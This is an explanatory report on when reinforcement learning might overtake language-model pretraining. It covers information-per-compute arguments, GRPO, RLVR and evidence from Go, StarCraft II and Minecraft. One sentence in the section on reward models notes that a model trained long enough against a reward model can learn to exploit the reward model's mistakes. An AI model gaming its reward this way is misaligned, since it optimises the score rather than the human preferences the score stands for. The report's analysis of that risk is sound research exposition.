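# When might reinforcement learning rival scaled language-model pretraining? The question of the compute crossover

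## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and four meanings of crossover

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, acquires its abilities in two main ways. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of mostly human-written text. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the model to score higher. For years developers put most of their computing power into pretraining, then used a comparatively small amount for RL to shape style and behaviour. That changed with reasoning models, which are trained with large amounts of RL to write out long chains of working before they answer. Developers must now divide the same hardware between the two methods. The question is whether, as budgets grow, RL becomes the better use of the next unit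 of computing, or even a substitute for pretraining, and if so at what budget or date.

### Pretraining and what it costs

Developers first split the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it would be 0.11. The training program then calculates how each of the model's parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) contributed to the loss, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that reduces it. The data needs no human labels because the text already contains the correct answer at every position.

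This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any document. But a user who types a question may get a list of further questions, since web pages sometimes continue that way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page and following a user's instructions are different objectives.

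Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) that the hardware performs. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, explains the six: running the model forward over one token costs about 2N operations, and working backward to find the adjustments costs about twice as much again. Take Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its pretraining took roughly 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The shortcut is a good one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked it against a component-by-component count for models of up to 6.8 billion parameters and found the two within about 10% of each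 other.

A scaling law is a fitted equation that predicts how a model's performance changes with the resources that go into training it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model sees more text. The originally published values for A, B, E and the exponents were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the data from a figure and traced the error to rounding and to a fitting procedure that stopped too early. Its corrected estimates are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

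With those values, a model of Chinchilla's size and data has a predicted loss of about 1.97. Ten times the compute, with N and D growing by equal factors, lowers it to 1.92, and another factor of ten lowers it to 1.89. Returns diminish, but a developer can predict by how much before paying for the run. The correction also left the practical advice unchanged. Parameters and tokens should grow by equal factors, at around 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the key results hold under three ways of counting the parameters.

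That work divided one budget between two claimants, a larger model and more text. RL is a third.

### Reinforcement learning on a maths problem and a chat prompt

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm. Suppose the prompt asks how many positive divisors 360 has, and the correct answer is 24. One training step runs roughly as follows.

1. The model writes several complete attempts, say eight. They differ, because the model picks each token partly at random. Each complete attempt is a rollout.
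2. A short program compares each final answer with 24 and gives a score of 1 or 0. Suppose two of the eight are right.
3. The algorithm turns each score into an "advantage": the score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right rollout gets +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in the rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, within a limit on how far one update can move the model.

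The model improves by producing more of what already worked, without ever being shown a correct derivation. A rollout can run to thousands of tokens but earns a single score, which the algorithm applies equally to every token, whereas pretraining provides a separate correction at each token. The theoretical case against RL's efficiency starts from this difference. RL also needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because if all eight rollouts are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the group yields no update.

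Now take a chat prompt: "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", one of the illustrative examples that Ouyang and colleagues give. No program can check the answer, so the score has to come from people, and people are too slow to read every rollout. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, had them rank different outputs for the same prompt, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output the contractors would prefer. The reward model then does the scoring. If four answers to the career question score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, and a GRPO update makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely. (Ouyang and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, in which a further network estimates the score to expect, and that estimate takes the place of the group average.)

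Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a model of human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it against an automatic check, such as whether a sum matches the known answer, whether software passes its tests, or whether a response has exactly three paragraphs as instructed. The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a fully open training recipe.

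The distinction matters for scaling because a reward model only approximates human preferences, and a model that trains against it for long enough can learn to exploit its mistakes. The known answer to a math problem stays reliable however long training runs, although a careless check can still accept bad work. But RLVR covers fewer tasks, since much of what people want from a chatbot has no known answer to check against. RLVR also has side effects, and *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists several, including models that decline less often when they should and models whose confidence matches their accuracy less closely.

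### The order of the stages

Developers usually pretrain first, then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates examples of good answers, and run RL last. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for RL, which is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. Lambert and colleagues added preference tuning between SFT and RL, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. RL was still a light final step in their 8-billion-parameter model, whose score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 31.5% after fine-tuning to 42.0% after preference tuning and 43.7% after RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

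*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining followed by SFT and then RLVR as the standard pipeline. Some developers skip SFT and run RL directly on the base model, but they still pretrain that model first.

### Four things "crossover" can mean

People who ask when RL will overtake pretraining may mean any of four events. The field has no agreed names for them, so the labels in this table were coined for this report.

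| Label | The point at which... | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-spending crossover | a model's RL compute equals its pretraining compute | company disclosures |
| Marginal-return crossover | the next unit of compute improves the model more if spent on RL than on pretraining | theory of learning per unit of compute; controlled experiments; analyses of benchmark curves |
| User-preference crossover | users prefer a model trained with RL to a much larger model trained without it | studies of chat quality |
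| From-scratch crossover | RL without pretraining on human text matches a pretrained model of equal compute | experiments without human data, in games and in language; some of the theory |

A prediction that RL will "catch up" by a certain year may be about spending or returns, and it has to be judged by whichever the forecaster meant. Forecasts therefore have no separate row in the table.

**Equal spending** occurs when the RL share, the fraction of a model's total training compute that goes to RL, reaches one half (leaving aside the small amount used for fine-tuning). Generating a token takes about 2N operations and learning from it about 6N, where N is the number of parameters. For a model of Chinchilla's size, a group of eight rollouts, each 10,000 tokens long, therefore takes around 4.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Matching Chinchilla's pretraining compute would take roughly 13 million such groups.

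The crossover point depends on whether compute is measured in FLOP or chip-hours. Wolfe writes that generating rollouts takes most of the compute in RL. That cannot be true of FLOP if learning from a token takes three times as many as generating it, but it makes sense for hardware time, because generation tends to use the chips less fully. RL could therefore match pretraining in chip-hours well before it does in FLOP. Shen and colleagues count in FLOP because clock time also depends on engineering factors that differ between the two stages.

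**Marginal return** is the meaning of crossover that should guide a developer's decisions, and equal spending is poor evidence that this crossover has happened. Suppose a developer has used 100 units of compute on pretraining and 20 on RL, and the model scores 70 on a test. Another 80 units of RL raise the score to 72 and make RL compute equal to pretraining compute. But suppose that putting those 80 units into pretraining instead, followed by the original 20 units of RL, would have raised the score to 76, and that the next unit of compute would still do more in pretraining. The developer has then passed the equal-spending crossover without passing the marginal-return crossover, by putting too much compute into RL.

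Conversely, a developer with a strong base model and an RL share of only 1% may gain far more from the next unit of RL than from the next unit of pretraining. A budget is well divided when the last unit of compute would yield the same gain in either place, and that balance need not fall at one half. It could fall at an RL share of 5% or 70%, and it could shift as budgets grow. The controlled experiments are designed to measure that shift.

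The crossover is hard to measure because progress in pretraining and RL is measured differently. Pretraining laws predict loss on text, while RL curves track reward on a set of tasks. Wolfe notes that RL curves also typically have a different shape, rising and then flattening toward a ceiling. A comparison needs a common test, and the choice of test can decide the result. For example, pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. If RL mainly makes a model choose reliably among answers it could already produce, pass@1 rises and pass@k hardly changes. Shen and colleagues argue that more compute should go to pretraining if RL mostly sharpens existing abilities, and to RL if it can discover new ones. Inference compute, which the finished model uses to produce an answer, complicates the comparison further. Reasoning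 models write much longer answers, so part of an apparent gain from RL training may come from using more compute on every question.

The oldest evidence is for crossover in **user preference**. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that their contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with fine-tuning and RLHF to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without either. In this sense, at least one crossover happened several years ago. The result tells us little about the other kinds of crossover, because both models were pretrained and a preferred answer does not necessarily come from a more capable model.

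The **from-scratch** crossover is the most radical, since it would make human text unnecessary. Shen and colleagues consider RL alone "not yet practical" for reasoning in language, because there are so many possible outputs that an untrained model almost never earns a reward. A model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about one chance in 10⁴⁷ of producing a particular ten-token answer, so group after group of rollouts would score zero and the model would not improve. Learning from scratch is easier in board games because there are few legal moves and, when two random players meet, one of them often wins.

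## Theory: how much each method learns per unit of compute

More generally, the argument is that RL teaches a model far less per unit of compute than pretraining does, because a score carries so little information. The untrained model that almost never earns a reward is the extreme case. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025), Toby Ord estimates that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. If he is right, the from-scratch crossover looks very remote. The marginal-return crossover is harder to judge because it also depends on how valuable the information is. The argument has no bearing on the crossovers defined by equal spending or user preference.

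### Counting the bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A model can learn at most about 16 bits from a single token of pretraining text, because that is how much information it takes to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. The amount falls as training proceeds. When a model has learned only how common each token is, its uncertainty about the next one is about 11 bits. Once it can use the context, Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain, and he uses that figure for most of the training run.

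In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model receives at most one bit of information per rollout. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and its May 2025 update used about 23,000. Ord therefore assumed rollouts of at least 10,000 tokens, which gives no more than 0.0001 bits per token. For engineering tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guessed that a rollout would need a million tokens, which gives at most a millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens of text would provide up to 30,000 bits. The comparison is slightly worse for RL when measured per FLOP, because generating the rollout adds about a third to the compute used per token.

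*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reached a similar figure at about the same time and also gives a proof. GRPO is a policy gradient method, which means that the update from each rollout is the direction that would make the rollout more likely, multiplied by the advantage. The training program can calculate the direction from the rollout alone, without any information about how answers are graded. Any information in the update about which answers are right must therefore come from the advantage, which is a single number. If that number can take B distinguishable values, the update holds at most log₂ B bits of this information, however large the model and however long the rollout.

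If each rollout provides at most one bit, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million RL rollouts, which is less than a megabyte. Thinking Machines Lab ran an experiment that fits the theory. It froze an 8-billion-parameter model and used RL to train only an add-on of 3 million parameters. On math problems, this worked as well as training the full model.

Ord's figure of 3 bits per token for pretraining is probably too high. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 converts to about 2.8 bits per token, which is close to his figure, but 1.82 of that 1.97 would remain even for a perfect predictor. The learnable remainder is about 0.2 bits. Ord checked his figure against the size of GPT-4, which he put at 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens, but he assumed that each parameter stores about 30 bits. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which neural networks stored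 2 bits per parameter. At that rate GPT-4 could have retained about 0.2 bits per token, the same as the estimate from Chinchilla's loss. RL's disadvantage at 10,000 tokens per rollout is then closer to a factor of 2,000 than 30,000, which is still very large.

### How the yield depends on the pass rate

One bit per rollout is the best case. If a model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is its entropy:

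H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, this comes to 1 bit. At 1%, a success is worth 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure is worth 0.014 bits, so the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both passes and failures. GRPO gets no update from a group that lacks either one. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* notes that this is true even when all the answers are right.

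| Pass rate | Bits per rollout | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% |

The yield also drops at the top of the range. Ord points out that this could be a problem for developers who need success rates above 99%, since a model that nearly always passes learns little from another pass.

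The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the pass rate central to his version of the argument in 2025. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that disputes much of the case against RL, agrees with him that pretraining must lift the pass rate to a useful level before RL can begin. Otherwise, much of the RL compute would go to a stage where each rollout teaches the model little. Suppose a model starts at one success in 100,000 attempts, and each tenfold improvement takes about the same compute. Then three of the five tenfold steps to full reliability come before the pass rate reaches 1%, while each rollout yields less than a tenth of a bit. The assumption of equal compute per step is a guess, since scaling laws describe loss, not pass rates, but the conclusion holds unless the early steps take unusually little compute.

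### A random model and a ten-token answer

Suppose a randomly initialized model with a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is asked a question with only one acceptable answer, ten tokens long. Each attempt has about one chance in 10⁴⁷ of being correct and takes 2 × 10⁹ × 10 = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The first success would therefore take about 2 × 10⁵⁷ FLOP on average, more than 10³³ times the compute used to pretrain Chinchilla. Until then the model learns almost nothing, since each failure rules out only one string.

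A pretrained model of the same size that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 100 attempts, or 2 × 10¹² FLOP. Pretraining it at 20 tokens per parameter took about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but the model can also apply what it learned to other questions.

The first number is so large because the example allows one right answer, gives no partial credit and offers no easier problems to start on. Even if the grader accepted a million different wordings, training would still take 2 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Partial credit would reduce the compute far more. If the score counted how many tokens were in the right place, the model could find the answer one position at a time, with about 50,000 guesses for each, and the 500,000 attempts would take 10¹⁶ FLOP. A curriculum that began with the first token of the answer and gradually lengthened the target would have a similar effect. But a grader that can mark every position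 already contains the whole answer, and a developer who has the whole answer could train the model on it as text instead.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar experiment with pretrained models instead of random ones. A model earned a reward only when its output contained a chosen line of film dialogue word for word. Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, produced the line 3.5% of the time before RL. It made no progress for about 40 training steps and then climbed to 99.9%. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and got no further than 10%. Qwen3-8B did not produce the line in 10,000 samples before training, or at any point afterwards.

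They then tried partial credit. When the reward measured how few edits would turn the output into the target line, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. On a single AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3.9% to 10.2% with a pass-or-fail reward, but to 92.2% when a second model gave credit for each of five intermediate steps. Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model has almost no chance of producing, but their results support a weaker claim, because both runs started from a model that already succeeded now and then. When the researchers first trained the model away from the correct AIME answer, so that it succeeded in none of 128 attempts, partial credit raised its average reward to around 0.6 but never produced a correct answer. They had also built the grader around the solution to that one problem, which no developer could do by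 hand for millions of problems.

### What a bit is worth

Ord's count treats every bit as equally useful, which he acknowledges may be wrong. Whether the model succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while pretraining also teaches the model to predict the exact wording of hasty forum comments. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* raised this objection in 2021, before reasoning models. It observes that an RL system gathers information in order to earn reward, so it has to weigh what it gives up to get each bit against how much that bit helps.

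*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a few bits of information can substantially improve a model. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 76% to 91% while changing only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes in all. SFT of the same 13 parameters on worked solutions reached only 83%, and SFT generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. Across six math benchmarks, RL on 13 parameters raised the model's average from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when RL could change all 7.6 billion.

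Morris and colleagues suggest why. A worked solution contains thousands of details, with nothing to mark which ones matter, so SFT pushes the model to learn them all. RL gives the model less information but separates the useful part from the rest. Features that help a rollout succeed repeatedly occur with high scores, while the effects of incidental features cancel out over many samples.

These results confirm Ord's premise but undermine the conclusion people tend to draw from it. The updates are tiny, at 26 bytes (208 bits), yet they produce a large gain in accuracy. They can do this only because the frozen parameters already hold nearly everything the task requires. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen in particular may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

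*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* uses the same idea to defend RL in general. It argues that pretraining supplies a great many bits about the wrong objective, while RL supplies a few about the right one, and that RL often produces strong gains within ten training steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512 rollouts per step, so ten steps supply at most 5,120 bits, one per rollout. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, those steps would process about 50 million tokens, compared with trillions in a pretraining run. The essay calls itself speculative and reports no experiments. It also accepts that RL can handle tasks a few bits away from what the base model already does, but cannot learn language from scratch, because that takes an enormous number of bits.

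### Getting more out of each rollout

The limit of one bit per rollout depends on the score and the algorithm, and developers can change both. A score with ten distinguishable levels could carry up to 3.3 bits. Ord notes that a 32-bit number would raise the theoretical limit to 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. That gain is small compared with a gap of several thousand.

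Grading every token closes much more of the gap. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model writes its own rollouts and a teacher model grades them token by token. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that the student reached 70% on the 2024 AIME after 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for RL. These figures come from the method's own developer, and the method requires a teacher that already has the skill.

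Pass-or-fail RL may be worthwhile for training that teacher. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter teacher was trained with RL and then taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student token by token. The student scored 79.3% on MATH, against 75.9% for an identical student trained directly with RL. The same teacher was less useful before its own RL, so training on the sparse score had taught it something that dense grading could then transfer efficiently. However, the experiment was about saving labelled problems, and a developer would also have to count the compute used to train the teacher.

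Developers can also keep the successful rollouts and train on them as ordinary text, as in STaR, ReST and RAFT, which *Iterative RandOpt* groups together. The model that wrote a rollout already gave its tokens a fair probability, so it learns only that the rollout passed, rather than receiving thousands of token-by-token corrections. At a pass rate of 1%, that information amounts to 6.6 bits and takes about 100 attempts to find. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, retraining a model on its own successes works less well than RL in practice, although a simple count of bits per token would predict the opposite. The same rollouts can teach far more to a weaker model that would never have written them, but that is again distillation.

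A deeper change would be to learn from what happens during the rollout as well as from the final score. An agent that runs a program sees error messages and file contents, and training it to predict them could extract many bits from a single attempt. For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab says the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. Current reasoning models are trained with these methods, so Ord's argument describes present practice fairly well, but it does not necessarily apply to RL in general.

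### From scratch and at the margin

The from-scratch crossover depends mainly on how much there is to learn. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which predates large language models, contains an early version of this argument. If a body of knowledge takes K bits to describe and the learner gets only rewards, the rewards must supply about K bits in total. That takes at least K attempts, and usually many more, because successes are rare at the beginning. By the same reasoning, little feedback can be enough when there is little to learn. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) proved that an algorithm can learn efficiently from one pass-or-fail label per attempt if the labels follow a rule of a known form with unknown parameters, but nobody has such a compact rule for all of written language.

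Suppose GPT-4's pretraining stored roughly 2 × 10¹² bits, at 2 bits per parameter. To learn as much from pass-or-fail scores, a model would need 2 × 10¹² rollouts, even if its pass rate stayed at 50% throughout. At 10,000 tokens each, those rollouts would take about 2,700 times the compute of the pretraining run. Shorter rollouts would reduce the compute, and a specialised model could work without most of those bits. But the estimate also leaves out the hardest part, which is getting a randomly initialised model to succeed half the time at any task.

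So for language, with pass-or-fail scores and current algorithms, a few more orders of magnitude of compute would not bring about the from-scratch crossover. That would require a different source of information. Some games provide one. In self-play at Go, for example, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the pass rate stays near 50%.

The marginal-return crossover compares two products. The next unit of compute does more in RL when

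(bits per FLOP in RL) × (value per bit in RL) > (bits per FLOP in pretraining) × (value per bit in pretraining)

Ord's argument compares only the number of bits per FLOP, not their value. On the corrected estimate, an RL bit would have to be worth a few thousand times as much as a pretraining bit to make up the difference at 10,000 tokens per rollout, and several hundred thousand times as much at a million tokens. The 13-parameter result makes the lower figure quite plausible for a narrow task that a pretrained model can nearly do, but no one has measured the value of a bit across the full range of tasks chatbots are used for.

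The answer also depends on how much compute the developer has already used on each method. Adding 1% to Chinchilla's pretraining compute would lower its predicted loss by about 0.0003, which no user would notice. The same compute would be enough for about a million RL rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, a fifth of the total for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. RL is plausibly the better use of that first 1%. We can't tell by counting bits whether this still holds when RL already takes up half the compute.

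RL's yield also changes during training. It rises about twelvefold as the pass rate climbs from 1% to 50%, and falls a hundredfold if the tasks grow from 10,000 tokens to a million. A better base model that starts at a 10% pass rate instead of 1% gets nearly six times as many bits from each rollout, so some of the return on pretraining shows up later, as more productive RL. Measured curves are better evidence of how these effects balance. For example, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from benchmark results that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

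Ord guesses that the shortage of information will make RL's gains narrow. Pretraining on text about everything improved models at thousands of things their developers never considered, while RL improves them at what the developers chose to reward. If he is right, the marginal-return crossover comes at a different compute budget for each test. It comes early for competition math, which developers train on heavily, and much later, if at all, for the many subjects that no one has written a grader for.

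## Experiments without human data: games and language

At least one from-scratch crossover has already happened, in the board game Go. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself and overtook a matching program that had learned from human games. DeepMind and OpenAI later ran similar comparisons in the video games StarCraft II and Minecraft, where RL from a random start made almost no progress. Language lacks most of the properties that made Go easy for RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and reinforcement pre-training, two well-known attempts to give RL a larger role in language models, started from a pretrained model.

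### AlphaGo Zero and its human-trained rival

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used a network that takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. During training, the program chooses each move by running a search of 1,600 steps, which uses the network's probabilities to find promising continuations and its estimates to evaluate the positions they lead to. The search produces its own move probabilities, which usually favour much stronger moves than the network's. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities toward those of the search, and its estimate of the winner toward the actual result of the game. The improved network makes later searches stronger, and their results are used to train it further.

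This arrangement avoids the limit of one bit per rollout because the search provides a target for all 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass) at every turn, so a 200-move game gives 200 detailed corrections. The search also plays far better than the network that learns from it. DeepMind's strongest version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. In effect, AlphaGo Zero was doing distillation in which the teacher was the student plus extra compute.

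For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture to predict the moves in a collection of human games, mostly by amateurs, and gave it the same kind of search. The human-trained player started well ahead because AlphaGo Zero began by placing stones at random. The paper plots this gap but doesn't give a number for it. AlphaGo Zero overtook the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of a three-day run. After 72 hours, it also beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0.

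The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves, matching 54.3% of those in professional games compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero, but it still lost to AlphaGo Zero. This result is the strongest evidence here for the view that human data can hold a learner back. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was also better at predicting who would win professional games, but the table of results shows a lower error for AlphaGo Zero.

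The crossing came early in wall-clock time, but only after a great many FLOP. Silver and colleagues give no FLOP total, but their figures allow an estimate. The network has about 22 million weights and applies nearly all of them at each of the board's 361 points, so evaluating one position takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games. At roughly 200 moves per game and 1,600 evaluations per move, playing them took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 4% of Chinchilla's pretraining compute. Training the network on those games took less than 10²⁰ FLOP.

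The human-trained network needed compute only for learning, because people had already played the games it learned from. Its training schedule was 800,000 batches long, which comes to about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if the batches were the same size as AlphaGo Zero's. On that estimate, AlphaGo Zero had used around 100 times as much compute by the 24-hour mark as the human-trained network used in total. Silver and colleagues write that pure RL needs "just a few more hours to train", which is fair about elapsed time but not about compute.

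So this was not strictly a crossover at equal compute, but more compute for the human-trained player would probably not have changed the result. That player was copying a fixed collection of mostly amateur games and could learn only so much from them, whereas AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did.

A second match is often cited as evidence that human data does lasting harm, though it does not isolate the effect of starting from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm and architecture but started from human games, and it also relied on handcrafted descriptions of the board. The evidence for self-play in other board games is stronger. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, a generalised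 version of the program, reached superhuman play in chess and shogi within 24 hours, also starting from random play.

### StarCraft II: human data throughout training

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, then improved through RL against a large population of other agents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al.) reports that AlphaStar ranked above 84% of ranked human players after imitation alone and above 99.8% after 44 days of RL.

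They also trained versions that relied less on the human games. On the scale below, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the easiest opponent built into the game scores 418.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None: RL from a random start | 149 |
| Imitation, with no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitating agent | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for drifting away from human play | 1,400 |
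| The same, plus rewards for following strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar could not match the easiest built-in opponent. The table also shows that RL added only 84 points when it used the human games just as a starting point. Most of the improvement came when the human games also constrained the agent during RL.

Vinyals and colleagues explain this with an example. Suppose an agent has learned to fight competently with ground units. Building aircraft would eventually be worthwhile, but an agent that builds a few and uses them badly will lose more often, so RL discourages the attempt. Getting from the first aircraft to an effective air force takes thousands of well-chosen actions, and random variation is very unlikely to produce them all. Human games show that the strategy exists and roughly how to carry it out.

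These tests used a simplified setup with one map, one match-up and a limit of 10 billion steps. A longer run from scratch might have done better, and an agent can also get help from sources other than human examples. OpenAI Five beat professionals at a simplified version of the video game Dota 2 after learning by self-play, with handcrafted rewards for intermediate progress. Designing those rewards also took human knowledge of the game, but in a more compact form than examples of human play.

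### Minecraft: partial credit that came too late

In Minecraft, players explore a world made of blocks and turn raw materials into tools. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an OpenAI model to play the game using online videos, which don't record the player's keystrokes or mouse movements. They first paid contractors to play while software recorded their actions, and used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer actions from video. That network then labelled 70,000 hours of online footage, and a second model learned to imitate the labelled actions. This is close to language pretraining, with keystrokes and mouse movements in place of tokens.

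The RL task was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which gives the agent about 12,000 actions. Proficient people usually need more than 20 minutes. The agent earned a reward for each item along the way, starting with a log of wood. Baker and colleagues ran RL for about 1.3 million episodes from three starting points:

| Starting point for RL | Final reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
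| Random | almost 0 | never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Pretrained on 70,000 hours of video | about 13 | mined iron ore and made furnaces |
| Same, then fine-tuned on videos of the early game | 25 | made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

The reward gave partial credit, which greatly reduced the compute needed to learn from scratch in the theoretical example of the ten-token answer. Partial credit did not help here because even the first item, a log, was out of reach. To get one, an agent facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive actions. If it attacks at random half the time, its chance of doing this is one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸, and the entire RL training run covered only around 10¹⁰ frames.

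The second agent got further before the same problem stopped it. It had seen videos of people smelting iron but was too unlikely to do it unprompted, so RL had no successes to reinforce. Fine-tuning on early-game videos got the third agent past this point. It mined diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, compared with 15% for human players with the same goal, though people made the pickaxe more often, in 12% of episodes.

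As in StarCraft II, the agent still needed the human data during RL. When Baker and colleagues removed a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes. The agent was apparently forgetting skills it would need later, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while it practised chopping trees.

The comparison was not at equal compute, because the pretrained agents had also used compute for pretraining. Pretraining the full-size model took about nine days on 720 GPUs, although RL used a smaller one. But nothing in the random-start curve suggests that a few times more RL would have closed the gap. DreamerV3, a later system developed partly at Google DeepMind, did better with a different kind of learning. It collected diamonds from a random start without human data, though with a simplified set of actions. It learned to predict what it would see next as well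 as how much reward it would get, so it learned much more from each attempt than it could have from the score alone.

### What Go has and conversation lacks

Go has few enough legal moves that even random play produces a winner, which gave AlphaGo Zero useful results to learn from in its first game. A chatbot that began by producing random text would almost never earn a reward, so it would have little to learn from.

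AlphaGo Zero also has a perfect simulator. The rules of Go determine which position follows any move, so its search can look ahead without error. The World Economic Forum (2017) welcomed AlphaGo Zero but pointed out that Go has none of the messiness of most real-world problems. In a conversation, the next state depends on what the other person says. Predicting that requires a model of people, and the obvious way to build one is to train it on what people have written.

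Self-play in Go also provides an opponent of matched strength, and a short program can score the game exactly by counting territory. Conversation has no such opponent, and it has no exact score outside subjects like maths and programming. Developers who use a reward model instead of an exact score normally build it from a pretrained language model, so the training still depends on human text.

StarCraft II helps show which of these features matter most. Each game has a clear winner and AlphaStar had well-matched opponents, yet RL from scratch failed. The game lacks a small set of moves (an AlphaStar agent has about 10²⁶ choices at each step) and a reliable way to search ahead, and so does conversation.

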